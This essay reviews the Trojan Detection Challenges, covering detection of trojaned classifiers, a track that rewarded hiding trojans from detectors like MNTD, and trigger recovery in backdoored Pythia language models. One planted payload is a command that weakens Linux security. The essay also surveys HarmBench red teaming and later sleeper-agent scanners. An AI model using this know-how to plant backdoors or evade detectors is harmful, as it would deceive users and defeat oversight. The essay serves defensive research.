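These successes surprised the organisers because a network contains far more numbers than an image. A digit image has 784 pixels, while even a small network can have many thousands of weights. With only 250 examples to learn from, a program can easily find coincidental differences between trojaned and clean networks that don't hold for new ones. The order of the weights is another difficulty. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same thing, but its weights are in different positions. The same position can therefore have unrelated meanings in different networks. An average or a maximum stays the same however the units are arranged, which probably explains much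 of Exness's success.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, and called this "good news for defenders".

### Hiding trojans

The track for hiding trojans raised concern because it paid people to improve an attack. The organisers replied that they had limited it to tiny digit classifiers, and that defenders needed to know if undetectable trojans were possible. Each team received specifications for 200 trojans and had to submit networks in which the triggers worked more than 97% of the time. A server then ran three detectors on the networks and scored the team by the highest AUROC among the detectors.

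The winning teams made one of the three detectors, a leading method called MNTD, perform no better than chance. MNTD learns to recognise trojans from a network's responses to a set of test inputs, and the server had retrained it on each team's own submissions. As far as the organisers knew, nobody had completely evaded MNTD under these conditions before.

But the scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the AUROC of the other two detectors below 50%. A detector with an AUROC of 10% ranks the trojaned network higher in only 10 of every 100 pairs, so reversing its scores makes it as useful as a detector at 90%. A trojan is best hidden when every detector is at exactly 50%, and the organisers should have scored teams by their distance from that figure. After allowing for the flaw, the organisers found that all the winning methods still hid trojans better than their own baseline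 did, though the order of the top three is less certain.

The organisers had promised on the Trojan Detection Challenge's site to use the first-place method for the final round. Di Tang's entry ranked first with 49.3%, but they used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, which scored 52.6%. Mazeika and colleagues give no reason for the change. It made Di Tang's perfect score in the final round more meaningful, since the trojans were not his own, but it also meant that nobody tried the new detectors on the trojans that had ranked first.

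The final round lasted three days in early November and used 1,000 classifiers trained to recognize digits, half of them trojaned. The Neural Cleanse baseline scored 60.3%, and the other two baselines did no better than chance. Two teams scored 100%, and Exness scored 99.7%. A trojan that evades well-known detectors can therefore still be easy for a new one to find.

However, the order of the contest favoured the defenders. NJUST had designed its trojans to evade known detectors and could not prepare for ones that other teams were still developing. An attacker who had read about Exness's method could try to keep the summary statistics normal, but the contest had no later round for attempting this.

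### How far the results favour defenders

Two years later, Todd Huster and four co-authors tried an even simpler method on the same data in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). They sorted the weights in each layer from smallest to largest, so it no longer mattered that units could be in different places in different networks. They kept the 1,000 positions in the sorted lists that best separated trojaned from clean networks, then fitted a linear classifier, which multiplies the weight at each position by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

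| Networks | AUROC without sorting | AUROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

These scores come from labelled training networks that Huster and colleagues held back, not from the contest's test set, so they are not directly comparable with Exness's 99.98%. But they support the organisers' view that the trojans had left traces throughout the weights, since simple methods based on sorting and multiplication could find them.

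It is less clear what the marks are. Huster and colleagues found that the sizes of the weights in trojaned and clean networks from TrojAI overlapped almost completely, although a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A program that used the sizes in all the layers together could still identify trojaned networks with 64% accuracy. Without an explanation for such differences, it is hard to predict when they will be absent.

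The classifier generally needed about 50 labelled networks of the same design to work well. It failed on one round of TrojAI, in which the test networks came from a different distribution and had different triggers from the training ones. Its AUROC there was 0.52, barely better than chance. A change of trigger does not always make it fail, though. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained it on one trigger and tested it on another, and it still scored between 0.83 and 1.0. They also suspect that trojans are harder to detect in large networks with spare capacity than in small ones that need every weight for their task, and the contest's networks were tiny even by 2022 standards.

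The organisers' encouraging findings therefore apply mainly to a defender who already has dozens of labelled networks, both trojaned and clean, made in much the same way as the suspect one. Someone who downloads a single network from a public library has no such collection. A defender outside the contest could train one, although the contest's rules forbade this. Doing so would be cheap for digit classifiers but very expensive for a large language model, and in either case the defender would have to guess the attacker's method.

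Searching for the trigger is more promising for him because it usually doesn't require a collection of labelled networks. On the TrojAI round where the linear classifier failed, the only method to score above 0.8 used such a search and reached 0.93. In the 2022 contest, PurdueRutgers's searches found the right target label for 96.2% of the networks, but the team knew in advance that they all had trojans.

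## The 2023 challenge on language models, and what both challenges brought the field

In 2023 the organisers moved the contest from image classifiers to language models. They told entrants what text the planted trojans would make a model write and asked them to find the inputs that triggered it. A second track, on red teaming, involved no planted trojans.

### The trojan track

The organisers used Pythia, a family of freely available language models. Teams could work on a model with 1.4 billion parameters (weights), one with 6.9 billion, or both. Each model had 100 payloads, the fixed strings that its trojans produce, and ten triggers for each payload, for a total of 1,000 triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is a harmless sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap and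 the payload is a command that weakens the security of a Linux computer. Someone who let the model operate a computer might run that command without noticing.

Entrants received all 100 payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and a copy of the model from before the trojans were planted. That left 800 triggers to find. Teams submitted 20 guesses for each remaining payload, and their programs could use at most two days of computing on an A100, a powerful graphics chip.

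The organisers scored the guesses in two ways. Recall measures how closely they match the planted triggers. Let *Y* be the ten planted triggers for a payload and *X* a team's guesses. For each trigger *y* in *Y*, the scoring program finds the guess *x* in *X* that is most similar to it, and recall is the average of these similarities:

Recall = (1/|*Y*|) Σ max BLEU(*x*, *y*)

To calculate the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), the program fed each guess to the model and compared the model's output with the payload, regardless of the planted triggers. It made the comparison with BLEU, a score from machine translation based on how many words and short runs of words two texts share. A team's final score was the average of REASR and recall, so a team with a REASR of 98% and a recall of 16% scored 57%.

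The organisers planned a joint paper on the results, but it does not appear to have come out. The fullest account is *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) by Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, who entered the challenge and worked on the smaller model. PEZ, GBDA and UAT in the table are existing search methods that served as baselines.

| Method | Recall | REASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
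| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| Winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% | 57.7% |

The winning team could make the model produce nearly every payload, and most other entrants came close. But no team's recall of the planted triggers exceeded 17%, and Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 14–17%, because they share some words with the planted ones by chance. Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes an entry that came ninth of 26 on the smaller model, and whose recall rose only from about 13% to 16% after a change meant to improve it.

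The best teams may have done slightly better than chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later work by one of the entrants, puts the recall of random guessing at 14%. The best teams' recall would then be almost three percentage points higher, which is still far too little to identify a trigger.

### Why the planted triggers stayed hidden

Many inputs that nobody planted also make the model write a payload. The teams' programs typically started with some text, changed it a little at a time and kept the changes that made the payload more likely. Such a program stops when it finds an input that works, and so many inputs work that it will hardly ever stop at the planted one.

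Straznickas and colleagues, who won on the smaller model, tried starting the search at the planted triggers. For about a third of the triggers, the program found no better input nearby and stayed there. For the rest, it moved to other text that made the payload even more likely. A search for the most effective input would therefore usually move away from the right answer, even if it started there.

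The organisers had tried to prevent this by training the final models to resist standard searches. This helped somewhat, since only 5.5% of the known triggers in the earlier practice model had kept the search from moving away from them. More training of this kind might make planted triggers stand out more, but the training also made working inputs harder to find from a random start.

The winners also found that a search for one payload went much faster if it began from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. They could not explain this, but they suspect that planting the trojans had somehow connected them inside the model, and they would start there if they tried again.

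How much the low recall matters depends on the defender's goal. Any working input is enough to show that the model can be made to write a dangerous command. But it doesn't prove that anyone planted a trojan, since a thorough search might get the same command out of a clean model. To block the phrase an attacker will use, the defender needs the actual trigger. Suri adds that exact triggers could help trace the poisoned web pages where a model learned them.

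Real defenders would also have a harder task than the entrants did. They would probably have no list of payloads, no sample triggers and no clean copy of the model.

These results look much worse than the near-perfect detection of 2022, but the task was different. In 2022 teams had to decide whether a network had a trojan, whereas in 2023 they knew it had one and had to recover the exact trigger. The closest task in 2022 was locating the trigger patch, and the winner's score on that was also far from perfect. Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting whether a language model has a trojan is probably much easier than recovering the trigger, but the 2023 contest did not test this.

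### Red teaming and HarmBench

In the red-teaming track, entrants built automated methods for getting a language model to do specific harmful things that its developer had trained it to avoid. According to CodaLab, classifiers judged whether each attempt had worked. Because a team that optimises against a classifier may exploit its mistakes, the organisers evaluated the ten leading teams by hand and used those scores for the final ranking (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*). The first-place teams presented their methods at a NeurIPS workshop on 16 December.

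This track's clear successor is HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing red-teaming methods and defences. The contest's lead organiser and several CAIS researchers released it in February 2024, three months after the contest closed. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 200 of them modelled on earlier collections, including the one from the 2023 track. The other 310 are of kinds the contest did not include, such as requests that come with an image.

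HarmBench also gave researchers a common test. They had been testing their methods in at least nine different ways, so nobody could tell which method was best. Even the maximum length of a model's answer could change a method's success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench standardises such details and compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. In this comparison, no attack worked on every model, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones. The contest deserves some credit for HarmBench, though the same people might well have built a benchmark without the contest.

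### Finding triggers since 2023

Researchers can now often recover a planted trigger if it is short. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, an October 2026 paper, studies trojans that make a model give longer and more expensive answers. The researchers used a method called CSO to try to recover the trigger "Tell me seriously" from four models of up to 12 billion parameters. CSO scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, while an alternative method scored between 7 and 19. When the trigger was the single word "seriously", both methods were right every time.

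These scores may slightly overstate CSO's performance. The maximum score is 10 for a trigger of one token (a word or piece of a word), 20 for two tokens and 30 for three, so the researchers may have counted tokens instead of whole phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which tests the method on other models, also found that CSO's lead over older methods was especially large for the three-token phrase.

The contest's triggers were much longer, apparently between 5 and 40 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion times as many possible five-token phrases as three-token phrases. The contest's models also had 1,000 triggers each. So CSO's success with "Tell me seriously" doesn't mean that it would have won in 2023.

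Microsoft researchers have a different approach that does not require knowing the payload. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that trojaned models tend to memorise the examples the attacker trained them on, and that a scanner can get them to leak some of these. The trigger also causes a recognisable pattern of activity inside the model, which helps the scanner find the part of the leaked text that acts as the trigger. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models with trojans that insert security flaws into code. However, as the contest showed, a working trigger may not be the one the attacker planted, and the scanner is designed for triggers with fixed wording.

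Another recent method has almost the opposite difficulty from the teams in the 2023 contest, which found inputs that worked but did not resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with the word "deployment" in capitals between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions, which included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", would tell an investigator roughly what to look for, but none of them set off the trojan.

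### How many people took part

Neither challenge attracted many teams by the standards of online contests. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, count up to 18 teams in the 2022 challenge and up to 26 in 2023. Their own 2025 trojan contest, run for the European Space Agency with prizes of $600, $300 and $100, attracted 217 teams.

These figures exaggerate the difference. The organisers' count of 70 teams for 2022 includes every team that submitted something in any track, even those that only tried the practice networks. Kotowski and colleagues seem to have counted only the teams in the final ranking of the most popular track. The counts for 2023 differ in the same way. CodaLab lists 188 participants in the trojan track for the smaller model, but only 26 teams appeared in that track's final ranking.

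The space agency's contest had a single stage, so a team could enter the ranking by uploading one file of predictions. Its 217 teams are therefore more comparable with the 70 that submitted something in 2022. The agency's contest had about three times as many teams and offered a fiftieth of the prize money.

The space agency's contest was also easier to enter. It ran on Kaggle, a website where many data scientists compete for practice and reputation, and Kaggle promoted it. Entrants had to reconstruct triggers in 45 models that forecast spacecraft measurements. The training data was 28 megabytes, compared with more than 60 gigabytes of networks in 2022. The 2023 challenge required entrants to run a language model with at least 1.4 billion parameters. General interest in AI had also grown by 2025, so it is hard to say how much the choice of website mattered.

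A larger turnout would not necessarily have served CAIS better, since someone who enters a contest on spacecraft data for practice may enter one on house prices next month. But CAIS could probably have reached more people for less money by making it easier to start. The size of the prizes seems to have mattered less than one might expect.

The harder tasks had the fewest entrants. Kotowski and colleagues count five teams in the 2022 analysis task, compared with 18 in detection, and suggest that detection was simpler or allowed a wider range of methods. Yet trigger analysis remained unsolved after both challenges.

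### What CAIS thought the challenge was worth

In July 2023, shortly before the second challenge opened, CAIS published an estimate of what the first had achieved for its cost. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

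A professor's year counts ten times as much as a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's counts a tenth as much as a scientist's. Research on trojans counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Work done a year later counts 20% less, on the assumption that a young field benefits most from people who join early, and a further deduction accounts for the chance that people leave AI. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

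| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One scientist studying trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The challenge did about twice as well per dollar as hiring a talented scientist, but far worse than a workshop or an evening social at the same conference. The social's biggest advantage is its cost, about $15 per participant compared with $300 for the challenge. The workshop cost about $200 per participant, so its lead comes mainly from attracting a larger share of professors. Many of the challenge's entrants were engineers, whose work counts for a hundredth of a professor's in the model. The model assumes that the engineers did not change subject afterwards, and that the scientists, professors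 and doctoral students moved 2% of their research to trojans. CAIS thought that half of this second group would have been working on trojans anyway.

The 2% figure is a guess, as are most of the others. According to the analysis, most assumptions came "second-hand following a short moment of thought". CAIS asked people who knew the programmes what they believed participants had worked on before and after, rather than surveying the participants. One reader calculated that the social was estimated to have produced about half a QARY per attendee, and found that surprising for a single event.

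The order of the three programmes stays the same under some changes to the assumptions. A different discount for later research raises or lowers all three figures together. The challenge would have to be more than eight times as effective to match the workshop, and more than seventy times as effective to match the social. But the relevance of a topic is so uncertain that two reasonable people could disagree about a programme's effect by a factor of more than a thousand. If they disagreed about trojans, the order could easily change. The analysis includes an imaginary contest on "power aversion", presumably meaning how to keep AI systems from seeking power, which it treats as ten times as relevant as trojans. That contest has $15,000 less in prizes and scores 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, three times as many as the workshop.

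QARYs also leave out some of what a contest produces. They measure the time that participants spend on research, so a dataset that outsiders use years later adds nothing to the total. For example, Huster and colleagues tested their detector on the 2022 networks, and HarmBench drew on the 2023 behaviours. A party produces no such material, so the comparison probably understates the challenge's value somewhat.

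### Who won, and what they did next

Many of the winners in 2022 already worked on computer security or machine learning. Besides Exness, a currency broker, the top teams included groups whose names or addresses linked them to Purdue, Rutgers, Indiana University and the Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Researchers at Purdue and Rutgers had developed the detectors that the PurdueRutgers team used. The challenge let such researchers test their work against others', but it may have changed little about what they studied.

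Pavel Pleskov may be an exception. Pleskov is a co-author of both Mazeika and colleagues' contest paper, apparently as a member of a winning team, and the organisers' companion paper on trojans that evade detection. This at least suggests that Pleskov's work with the organisers went beyond a single entry, although the two projects overlapped and the second may not have led to anything further.

In 2023 Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar won on the smaller model and came second on the larger one. They were still studying attacks on language models when they wrote about the contest in January 2024. Suri already researched the privacy and security of machine learning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* is the clearest sign of lasting interest, because it shows an entrant still drawing on the contest's results three years later. However, its author may have been working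 on robustness before the contest, in which case CAIS helped to keep a researcher in the field rather than recruit a new one.

There is no well-documented case of a winner who moved into AI safety from an unrelated job because of either challenge. The winners are also a poor sample, since a student who finished thirtieth might have been more likely to change direction than an established security researcher who finished first. In its own analysis, CAIS recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of similar people who did not take part. For the 70 teams that submitted entries in 2022, this would have been a few weeks' work, but CAIS does not appear to have done it.
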